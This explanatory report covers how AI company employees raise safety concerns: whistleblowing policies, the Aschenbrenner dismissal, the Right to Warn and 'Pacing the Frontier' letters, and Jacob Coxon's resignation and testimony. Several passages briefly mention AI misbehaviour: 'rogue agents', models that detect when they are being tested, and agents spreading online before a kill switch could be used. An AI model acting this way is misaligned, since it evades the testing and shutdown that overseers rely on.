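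Employees who get no answer, or who are afraid to ask, can use the Integrity Line, a hotline that OpenAI introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). The Compliance team runs it, tracks each report and can exchange messages with anonymous reporters. If a report alleges a breach of the law or company policy, investigators collect documents, interview people and decide whether the breach occurred. They then agree on the outcome with the appropriate manager, and OpenAI may notify the audit committee of its board. OpenAI aims to acknowledge these reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days.

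At OpenAI, AI safety concerns go through a weaker process, which is "not considered a formal investigation". Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can take the matter to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the right people are already dealing with it. That doesn't help an employee who disagrees with the decision those people made. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no way for an employee to appeal or to go directly to the committee.

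It is unclear which process would apply to a security flaw. Suppose an engineer discovers that any employee can copy the model weights. If nobody has broken a rule, this might not count as misconduct. It could count as an AI safety concern, because a stolen model might harm the public, but OpenAI doesn't promise to investigate those concerns. An engineer who copies a file to prove the flaw is real may be committing misconduct, since the policy prohibits bypassing access controls.

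Anthropic employees who think the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its main safety framework, can report this to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In December 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Reports about the officer's own behaviour go to Anthropic's president. Naming one person makes it clear who has to act, but a founder also has a lot to lose if a report delays a product.

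Few companies have a comparable post. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks of 12 companies and found that only Anthropic's described a dedicated risk executive in detail. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors, who could check whether an executive had handled a concern properly. The scores measure written commitments, so some companies may do more in practice.

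The board can overrule the executives but depends on them for much of its information. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, said Sam Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said Altman always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" when directors raised a problem, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

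Even executives can hesitate to approach a board. Toner said that two of them told the directors about a "toxic atmosphere" under Altman only after a long period of not feeling comfortable doing so (ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*). The board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then signed a letter calling for his return, and he was back within days. The board had the most formal power, but it could not make its decision last without the staff's support.

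### The Aschenbrenner case

The New York Times reported that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of OpenAI's superalignment team, had sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. His team studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he raised security concerns and that the company dismissed him in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. OpenAI dismissed a second researcher at the same time. Woo and Palazzolo first reported Aschenbrenner's dismissal in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, citing one unnamed person.

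Aschenbrenner gave his version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024. He said he first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of company leaders, most of whom found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. The board then pressed the company's leaders about security, and within days he learned that the leaders were very unhappy with him. He said the human resources department gave him an official warning, and someone there told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

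The alleged leak concerned a different document, in which Aschenbrenner had written down ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to human-level AI. He had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback. He said that sharing documents this way was normal at the company and that he had removed a sensitive reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He considered this already public because OpenAI had announced a four-year plan for the superalignment team.

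OpenAI found the document after a lawyer questioned Aschenbrenner and the company searched his digital records. He said the lawyer asked about his views on security and government involvement in AI, and about his team's loyalty to the company. OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming, because he did not at first remember who had received the document. He said the company told him explicitly that the security memo was the reason it was firing him instead of giving him another warning.

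OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but that they "did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times article. In a part of the statement that CryptoSlate quotes, she also rejected his description of the company's security, "notably this incident", which she said OpenAI had dealt with and reported to the board before he joined.

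The two sides may be talking about different incidents. Bourgeois was responding to questions about the hack of OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023. If OpenAI dealt with that hack before hiring Aschenbrenner, it can't have happened a few weeks after he wrote his memo. In that case, Aschenbrenner either was referring to another incident that OpenAI has not made public or misremembered the order of events, and OpenAI's reply doesn't make clear which.

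Aschenbrenner admits sharing the document, and OpenAI could have considered that a real breach of its rules. He does not claim that the memo was the only reason for his dismissal, but says he would have received only a warning for sharing the document if he had not been warned before. OpenAI's statement contradicts him, and only a record of the decision could show who is right. Aschenbrenner's account is much more detailed and includes some admissions against himself, such as that he was not always diplomatic. OpenAI's published replies do not address whether it warned him for writing to the board, which is the part of his story most likely to discourage other employees.

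OpenAI's current policy would only partly help someone in his position. It prohibits retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith, and an official warning for doing so could count as retaliation. But "performance management" does not count, and a company could describe a warning about someone's manner that way. The policy doesn't list board members among those who can receive concerns, although OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, that staff could report to board members. Sending an internal document to outside researchers without permission would still be misconduct.

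### What the written policies promise

Two of the five companies compared below have published a dedicated policy. OpenAI published its first in October 2024, after a scandal over its exit agreements, and a longer one in January 2026. Anthropic published a partial policy in December 2025. The entries for these two companies come from their policies and AIWI's reviews of them. The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI come mostly from the companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute in November 2025. Meta does not appear in the institute's results.

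| Company | Public? | Who may report | Anonymous reports | Protection from retaliation | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Employees, interns, contractors and other workers | Yes, by hotline | Retaliation can lead to dismissal | Mainly Compliance; independence unclear |
| Anthropic | Partly: RSP violations only | Employees, board members and apparently research partners | Yes, through an outside provider | Covers reports of RSP violations | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president |
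| Google DeepMind | Only Google's general code of conduct | Current and former staff, contractors, suppliers, research partners | Yes, with technical protection | Seven forms of retaliation prohibited | A function that it says can investigate senior managers |
| Meta | No | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| xAI | No | Not published | Yes, but no technical protection specified | No specific forms or penalties listed | A function that it says can investigate senior managers |

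Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its policy was public because its code of conduct is public. In January 2026, AIWI still counted the company, along with Meta and xAI, among those that had not published a policy. AIWI's view is more useful to an employee, because a general code of conduct doesn't cover who will read a report about model security or how long they will take.

Google DeepMind's answers were otherwise among the best. It promised a final outcome within 90 days and the right to go to a regulator if it missed its deadlines. But AIWI notes that a study of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands ranked Google's whistleblowing system in the bottom three. The study covered Google as a whole, so it doesn't prove the answers about Google DeepMind are wrong, but it is a reason to check them against the internal policies.

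The companies' answers about the independence of their whistleblowing staff also need checking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that these staff could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. Two months later, AIWI could not tell from OpenAI's new policy how independent the Compliance team was from executives, the legal department or human resources. A company's lawyers have a duty to protect the company, which may conflict with the interests of the person reporting.

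The range of concerns a policy covers can matter as much as who investigates them. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy explicitly covers only violations of laws and regulations. Leaving a server easy for a foreign intelligence service to break into might not violate any law, so an engineer who noticed the weakness would have no clear right to report it under that policy. Anthropic has an emergency system for harmful uses of its products and a forum for suggesting safety improvements, but its anonymous channel is for suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). If Anthropic loosened a security commitment in the RSP, staff might no longer be able to use that channel to report a weakness they could have reported before.

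Outside pressure appears to have improved some policies. AIWI and a group of experts reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and sent the company 13 recommendations. The 2026 version at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the review arrived, so the changes can't all be attributed to the review. Only two months earlier, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that it had no specific timelines for handling reports, and the new policy includes them.

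Another company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI asked AI companies to publish their reporting policies, according to The Information, which did not name the company. It is unclear what secret the letter was meant to protect, since a reporting procedure contains no model weights or training methods.

### Do employees know and trust the channels?

There is no good public estimate of how many employees trust these channels. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and concluded that a large share did not know about or understand their company's whistleblowing system. It did not publish the percentage, the number of people it interviewed, or the sample size of its anonymous survey. One respondent found it uncomfortable to ask about the procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation".

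These answers show that some employees distrust the channels, but not how many do. People with bad experiences may also be more likely to answer a survey by an organisation that supports whistleblowers. AIWI developed a survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. However, AIWI uses the results for its own strategy and research and does not compare companies.

One former insider said that managers at their company automatically received a notice when an employee took part in training on internal whistleblowing. An employee could therefore attract attention just by learning how to make a confidential report, which could discourage people from raising concerns. AIWI did not name the company, and the account comes from one person, but any company could easily check whether its own training system does this.

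### Why people stay silent

Employees who raise concerns risk losing their jobs and a lot of money. Most of OpenAI's staff work "at will", so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and dismissal could cost them large future payouts, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. A company's promise not to retaliate may not protect them much. AIWI warns that internal policies do not usually create rights that employees can enforce in court.

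AIWI also cites SEC data showing that in 95 per cent of documented retaliation cases, the employee had first reported internally. The figure sounds worse than it is, because most people report internally first anyway, and a company can't retaliate for a confidential SEC report it doesn't know about. But it is still a good reason to doubt that using the official internal channel keeps an employee safe.

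Some employees stay silent to keep their influence. For example, a safety researcher might usually be able to persuade a product team to add one more test before a launch. If she files a formal report about the team's manager, the team may not invite her to the next meeting. She might decide that she can prevent more harm by saying less, and she could be right. But if every careful researcher makes the same decision, the board won't hear about their concerns.

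Loyalty to colleagues can have the same effect, particularly when a company is in trouble. Aschenbrenner was one of the few OpenAI employees who did not sign the letter supporting Altman, and he said he felt pressure to sign. Months later, the company's lawyer asked him what he had been doing during those events, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. Colleagues who heard this might reasonably conclude that the company would remember whose side they took.

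Reorganisations can leave a concern with nobody responsible for it. Both leaders of the superalignment team left OpenAI in May 2024, and the team dissolved. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had also decided not to keep its promise to give the team's work 20 per cent of its computing power. A researcher who had spent months convincing those leaders of a problem would have had to start again with new managers, who might have different priorities.

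Other employees expect that raising a concern will change nothing. One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders understood the risk of Chinese espionage but didn't care, because better security might make them lose the race while poor security would bring "a slap on the wrist" at most. The researcher called this a guess and had no direct knowledge of the leaders' thinking. Still, this belief helps explain why employees stay silent, since those who hold it have little reason to risk their careers by repeating a warning their leaders already understand.

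### When secrecy suppresses warnings

Good defences against spies make all of these problems harder to solve. A company that fears theft divides its work into compartments, so that each employee sees only what the job requires. This limits what one spy can steal, but it also makes it harder for honest employees to notice problems. An engineer may see a strange connection between two servers without knowing that a model on one of them has just failed a safety test. A similar gap in knowledge undermined OpenAI's response to its agents' message board before the Hugging Face breach.

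Compartments also weaken anonymity. If only six people know about a flaw, rather than 2,000, their manager can probably guess who reported it, however well the hotline hides the reporter's identity. Anonymity therefore offers the least protection on the most sensitive projects, which have the smallest compartments and where a warning may matter most.

Searches for leaks can discourage conversations that have nothing to do with spying. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that AI companies were trying "to crack down on" technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. Harris and Harris cite only this researcher for the claim, and they don't name the companies or describe any punishment. The claim does fit their own experience, since a researcher discreetly took Jeremie Harris aside during a company tour to talk about the pair's recommendations to the government. Harris and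 Harris also report that executives at some top companies had shut down researchers' calls for better security.

The monitoring of messages and phones that Harris and Harris recommend could catch a spy who sends training methods to Beijing, but it would also identify an employee who calls a congressional office. To protect whistleblowers, a company that adopted it would need to prevent its security staff from passing on the names of people who contact officials.

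OpenAI's policy now allows staff to report to outside authorities, including Congress, without telling the company first. The policy still forbids disclosing trade secrets except in legally protected reports, and OpenAI justifies this ban partly on national security grounds. An engineer who wants to explain why a model is easy to steal may have to describe how the company stores it. The ban is reasonable, since a public description could help a thief, but the engineer has to work out which details are safe to share while worrying about being fired for leaking.

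Outside reviewers could make it easier for employees to raise concerns. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that independent experts check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. They cite research showing that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior managers. But they expect some employees to censor themselves, and every reviewer is another person who could leak or steal information. In one case they describe, an insider at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One.

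Companies can reduce that risk by vetting reviewers, restricting their access and recording which files they open. They should be more careful about recording whom the reviewers interview, because a manager could use that list to look for the source of a complaint. A company could also give each compartment a trusted contact who is outside its chain of command and cleared to hear the details, so that an employee could explain a secret problem without having to decide what to leave out.

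### When internal pressure works

Internal warnings sometimes have an effect even when the employee who raises them suffers for it. Aschenbrenner says his memo led the board to question OpenAI's leaders about security. The company later created its Safety and Security Committee, whose members include Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. There is no public evidence that the memo led to the committee, but directors now have a formal place to ask such questions.

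AIWI studied six named technology whistleblowers, all of whom had tried internal channels before going outside the company. In every case, the company changed something. Shane Jones warned Microsoft that its image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexual pictures. Microsoft kept the product on sale but updated some of its safety features. Google's executives blocked Timnit Gebru's research on AI ethics and she lost her job, but her case contributed to the creation of a responsible AI unit at the company.

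These cases are only modest evidence that internal channels work, because the changes came after the whistleblowers had also gone outside the company. AIWI could study the cases by name only because they had become public. The Google employees who ended the company's work on Project Maven in 2018 had more success with internal pressure, but there were thousands of them, and one engineer who knows about a secret flaw can't collect thousands of signatures without revealing it.

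Many successful internal reports probably never become public. If an engineer reports an exposed password and a colleague changes it that afternoon, neither has a reason to tell a journalist. Published cases therefore make internal reporting look less effective than it is. Companies could correct this by publishing how many reports they receive, how many they resolve and how many of the employees who made them later leave. None of the major AI companies regularly does so. Anthropic has committed to monitoring and reviewing its reporting system and, in a review with METR, informally shared some information about the system's use.

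A high number of internal reports would not necessarily reflect badly on an AI company. A 2020 study from George Washington University, which AIWI cites, examined nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits. Well-run companies may have both more reports and fewer violations, so the study doesn't prove that the reports prevented the fines. But a company that gets no reports through its hotline should probably ask whether its employees are afraid to use it.

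## How do concerns reach the public and the government?

An employee who has given up on a company's internal channels can talk to an outside investigator or a reporter, sign a joint letter, resign in public, testify on the record or contact an official directly. So far the most specific claims have come from people who stayed anonymous. Those who gave their names have mostly offered judgments and forecasts, partly because a company can easily fire a named person who reveals a secret.

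### Speaking anonymously

Confidential interviews can produce details that no open letter would contain, such as the security flaws that Gladstone's source at OpenAI described. But readers of Time's article on the first round of interviews, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, could not question the people interviewed.

Reporters can also protect a source's name, and they usually ask the company for a reply. The New York Times spoke to a dozen employees of several companies for its account of the week Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. According to the reprint in The Irish Times, six people said staff were urging top executives to pause development, and nine described meetings after the Hugging Face hack at which employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed what to do. Such counts are more useful than "insiders say" because readers can see how many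 people support each claim.

Employees can still be fired for sharing information. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents, according to Dugan in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she had not been involved and didn't know whether that was why they were fired. She added that OpenAI has strong policies against retaliation for reporting safety concerns, but that sharing internal documents without permission is still misconduct.

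### The Right to Warn letter

The first prominent joint letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was about employees' right to speak. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published it on June 4, 2024. They argued that AI companies know far more than anyone else about the dangers of their systems and the quality of their defences, but have only weak duties to inform governments and none to inform the public. They said employees could fill this gap, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped them, and ordinary whistleblower protections did not help much because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

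Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Time. Five still worked at the companies, and of those only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed by name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

| Request to the companies | What has happened since |
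|---|---|
| Do not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding equity that a worker has earned | OpenAI says it has reversed its restrictive exit policy |
| Provide a verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI and Anthropic accept anonymous reports, but mainly handle them internally |
| Let staff raise risks in public and with outside bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets | OpenAI allows reports to outside authorities, and some Anthropic staff have criticised the industry openly |
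| Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | Neither company's published policy promises this |

No company's published policy meets all four requests. The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept because it would let an employee decide that the other routes had failed and then publish internal information. But the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first.

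The letter did not cause every improvement. OpenAI's hotline predated it, and the reversal of the exit policy probably did too, since Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* mentioned the reversal when it reported on the letter. The scandal over exit agreements could also explain the policy on raising concerns that OpenAI published four months after the letter.

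One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given up his OpenAI equity because he refused a confidentiality agreement that would have kept him from criticising the company, according to Quartz. He told The Washington Post that he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly". OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois replied that the company agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", according to the reprint in Stars and Stripes.

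### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

Two years later, far more employees signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 28, 2026), and their bosses signed it too. The statement says that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk capabilities would then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. It adds that time might be needed to deal with new risks, build security measures and strengthen oversight, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

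The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not propose a speed limit, an agency or an event that would trigger a slowdown. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

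The statement also left open what the tools would be. If the United States and China agreed that no developer would let AI systems run more than half of its research, inspectors would need a way to measure that share, access to models that the companies use only internally, and some assurance that no developer was running more AI-led research in a secret data centre. None of this would be easy, which is a good reason to start early. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, signed but wrote that "much more clarity" was needed about what pacing means.

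Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The organisers verified the signatories' identities, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). The statement had 1,134 signatories on launch day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). A copy of the list captured that day in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 867 gave their names and 267 were anonymous. Of the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total had passed 1,300 by August 4, according to Josh Gottheimer's office.

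Fewer than a quarter of the first-day signatories hid their names, compared with almost half in 2024. Signing had become safer, since an Anthropic engineer who signed was publicly agreeing with the chief executive. The request was also aimed at the government, whereas the Right to Warn signatories had accused their own industry of avoiding oversight. The larger number is therefore good evidence that the request had wide support, but weaker evidence that employees had become more willing to criticise their employers. Nanda and Daniel Ziegler, who had left OpenAI before 2024 and now worked at Anthropic, signed both the request and Right to Warn.

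Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement the day it appeared. Anthropic said its research on recursive self-improvement from the previous month pointed to the need for such tools, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, alongside other labs and the open-source community. Google had not yet commented officially, though Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, had signed. Meta's chief scientist signed, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, posted the same day that talk of AI doom and centralised regulation was itself more dangerous, according to Huxiu.

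### Disagreement about the statement

Huxiu reported that some academics and people in the industry suspected a commercial motive, thinking that leading companies had lost ground and were trying to change the rules through regulation. Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He is in a better position than most to judge his colleagues' motives, but sincere employees can still support a policy that happens to help their company. His reply therefore addresses the accusation of dishonesty but not the effects of the rules.

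Others thought the statement was too weak. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, objected that the statement opened by calling a good future "not guaranteed". He said that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, they would close it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agreed that the wording was soft but defended it, saying a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures.

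The personal comments show that the soft wording covered many different views. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, warned that pacing could do more harm than good without proper care, and signed because he thought careful planning would be better than improvising in a crisis. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. The signatures therefore show broad agreement that governments should prepare, but not agreement that they should act now.

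Rivalry between countries was a common theme. Carroll wrote of an international race that "no nation will win, and we will all lose together". Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought American companies could probably coordinate with each other and that the larger threat was "a geopolitical arms race with China". He feared that governments would accept terrible risks to avoid losing, and compared this to the Manhattan Project testing a nuclear bomb despite early concerns that it might ignite the atmosphere.

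Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wrote that the United States "should maintain its edge in AI" and should not slow down while competitors continue. He thought any agreement would have to be enforceable and keep countries outside it from gaining an advantage. Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, was more hopeful, writing that China had shown a desire to collaborate on safety. O'Callahan also thought an agreement was possible, partly because leading Chinese companies publish their weights and outsiders would notice if they stopped. But a company could still publish one model and keep a stronger one to itself.

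One signatory, Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software flaws. She called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary, but argued that it would be unsafe to wait for a crisis to invent it. Another signatory, an anonymous Meta employee, thought people had exaggerated the most advanced models' hacking skills, but worried that even moderately capable models could attack poorly protected hospitals around the clock.

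Few comments were about the writer's own employer. Swante Scholz, at Google, came closest, writing "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". Most commenters blamed competition in general, which is easier to do in public and gives a company less to respond to.

Gottheimer endorsed the statement within a week. The signatories were appealing to a government whose policy was changing quickly. Nolan describes two months in which the Trump administration restricted frontier models and selectively released them, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. So the government had already slowed some releases, though with much less planning than the signatories wanted.

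### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon signed "Pacing the Frontier" as an Anthropic employee. Six weeks later, on September 8, he resigned and wrote on X that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly". He said both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also said executives used moderate language with the press but expressed their fear in private.

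Coxon was 27 and had worked on pre-training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He joined Anthropic in May because he reportedly considered it more open about safety. Events such as the Hugging Face hack changed his mind about staying in the industry. He told his bosses at Anthropic about his concerns and considered moving to a safety job there, but even this "felt like being complicit in the race", according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. Before leaving, he met Kokotajlo, who told him that quitting was the right decision.

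He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have become his to keep. He therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said in Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He did keep equity in OpenAI, but he probably wasn't trying to raise its value, since he called that company irresponsible and demanded a slowdown. Giving up his Anthropic equity is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though it doesn't show that his forecast is right.

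His argument was mainly about the future. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. He also said that the models could now detect when someone was testing them.

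This charge is narrower than his first post suggested. Coxon described no hidden accident, security flaw or broken rule at Anthropic, so an investigator would have had little to check. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but also called it reckless to ignore people who see unreleased models. Coxon's claim that colleagues shared his fear was easier to check, because some of them confirmed it.

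Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both lead safety research at Anthropic, agreed publicly within hours. Hubinger also said current models posed a relatively low risk but he was worried about future superintelligence, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Both were still employed there when they spoke, and Marks said he was speaking in a personal capacity. By that Thursday, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google had announced their own resignations. Engels told NBC News that "there are no adults in the room," according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*.

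Coxon's post, which had more than 115 million views, made a point already familiar inside Anthropic. One employee wrote to colleagues, "Jacob took the group chat public," according to The Irish Times. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, said employees had long avoided speaking too publicly because they were afraid of seeming alarmist. The post let them say more without standing out.

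### Organising across companies

After the resignation, employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google talked in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners about how to raise awareness of the risks. One result was the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which Pamela Mishkin announced that Thursday. It began as an informal project to create stronger safeguards and help workers act together when a company breaks its safety commitments. Mishkin encouraged employees who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

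Collectively refusing to do particular work is a useful alternative to resigning, because a researcher who leaves can no longer refuse. Suppose a company promises to test every model for a month before using it internally, then cuts the test to a week. Managers can easily replace one engineer who objects, but they have to negotiate if all 30 people who can run the training system object. A coalition that spans rival companies also has to keep its members from sharing company secrets with one another, or the companies will have a legitimate reason to stop them from taking part.

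### Testimony on the record

Insiders can explain more in recorded testimony than in a post or by signing a statement. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, has collected video testimonies, which let viewers hear an argument in the speaker's own words. But the organisation that makes such recordings chooses whom to film and what to publish, and nobody from the company is there to dispute a claim.

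On October 5, Coxon appeared at a public hearing of the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. He said it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to AI" and that this might end in extinction. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, joined remotely. Turner described misaligned AI in national security terms, saying that the country was racing to build "our own adversary here at home".

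OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives to the same hearing after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. SpaceX's AI unit did not attend, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena. Menin asked the executives to put a number on the worst-case risk, a question that no open letter had forced a company to answer in public. Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that a chance of 1, 10 or 20 per cent would be equally unacceptable.

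### Direct contact with officials

Employees can give officials details that would be dangerous to publish, such as how to access a company's model weights. Most of these conversations stay private, so outsiders can't tell how often they happen or what they achieve. Employees also compete with their bosses for officials' attention. White House officials have regularly held calls with Sam Altman and with Anthropic executives, and some chief executives contact President Trump directly, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

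Government officials may not believe the employees who reach them. An anonymous Anthropic employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wrote that many politicians still seemed to think the models' abilities "might be marketing". Endorsements from executives can add to this suspicion. Vice President JD Vance said that companies begging the government to regulate them felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

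The six routes compare as follows:

| Route | What it reveals | What it costs the speaker | What has followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential interviews | Specific flaws, from unnamed people | Little, unless the company identifies the source | Two Gladstone reports, one of which circulated unredacted in the White House |
| Reporters | Incidents and internal arguments | Possible dismissal for leaking | Public replies from the companies |
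| Joint letters | How many people share a view, with few new facts | Little when executives also sign, more when staff sign alone | Company endorsements and support from a congressman |
| Public resignation | One person's reasons | A job and sometimes equity | Wide publicity, more resignations and calls for new laws |
| Recorded testimony | A longer argument, sometimes under questioning | Lasting public exposure | Company representatives answered lawmakers' questions |
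| Contact with officials | Possibly secrets that nobody should publish | Suspicion of leaking | Mostly unknown |

"We Will Not Be Divided" is a joint letter whose signatories took a greater risk than those of the other joint letters, because they were opposing a customer their employers wanted.

The best way to raise a concern depends on what the employee knows. An engineer who has found an unlocked server should tell an official or a trusted investigator, because publicity would help a thief. A researcher who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast has no secret to protect and can do more by speaking openly. The routes also work better together. Coxon's claim about private fears would have been much weaker without the colleagues who confirmed it and the letter that more than a thousand people had already signed.

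### What changed afterwards

Company leaders quickly changed how they spoke about the pace of AI development. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two people at the meeting. On September 12, Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support.

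The timing suggests staff pressure mattered, and several people said employees had asked executives for a pause that week. But Amodei had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and top OpenAI leaders had described AI as entering a frightening phase only days before Coxon resigned, so these executives may have been moving in this direction anyway. Anthropic's later decision to postpone training its next model is even harder to attribute to one resignation, because the company was also trying to improve its security.

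Members of both parties in Congress responded. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special House session on AI. Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations. Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wanted a new regulatory agency.

The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon's post with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same legislation. He probably helped, but much of the work had begun earlier. Sanders and the Republican senator Ted Cruz had already been working on separate bills, and Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, called the post "exhibit number 739" for passing the existing AI Kill Switch Bill. Coxon doubted that a kill switch would work for long, since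 AI agents might spread across the internet before anyone used it. Although he had just called two of the companies irresponsible, he suggested on NBC that they regulate themselves while Congress prepared lasting rules.

President Trump opposed the calls for a slowdown. He said after Amodei's essay that the country needed no AI regulation except a "strong and smart president", and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, largely deferred to the White House, according to Mediafax's *Liderii din domeniul tehnologiei solicită reglementarea inteligenței artificiale*, which summarises an Associated Press report.

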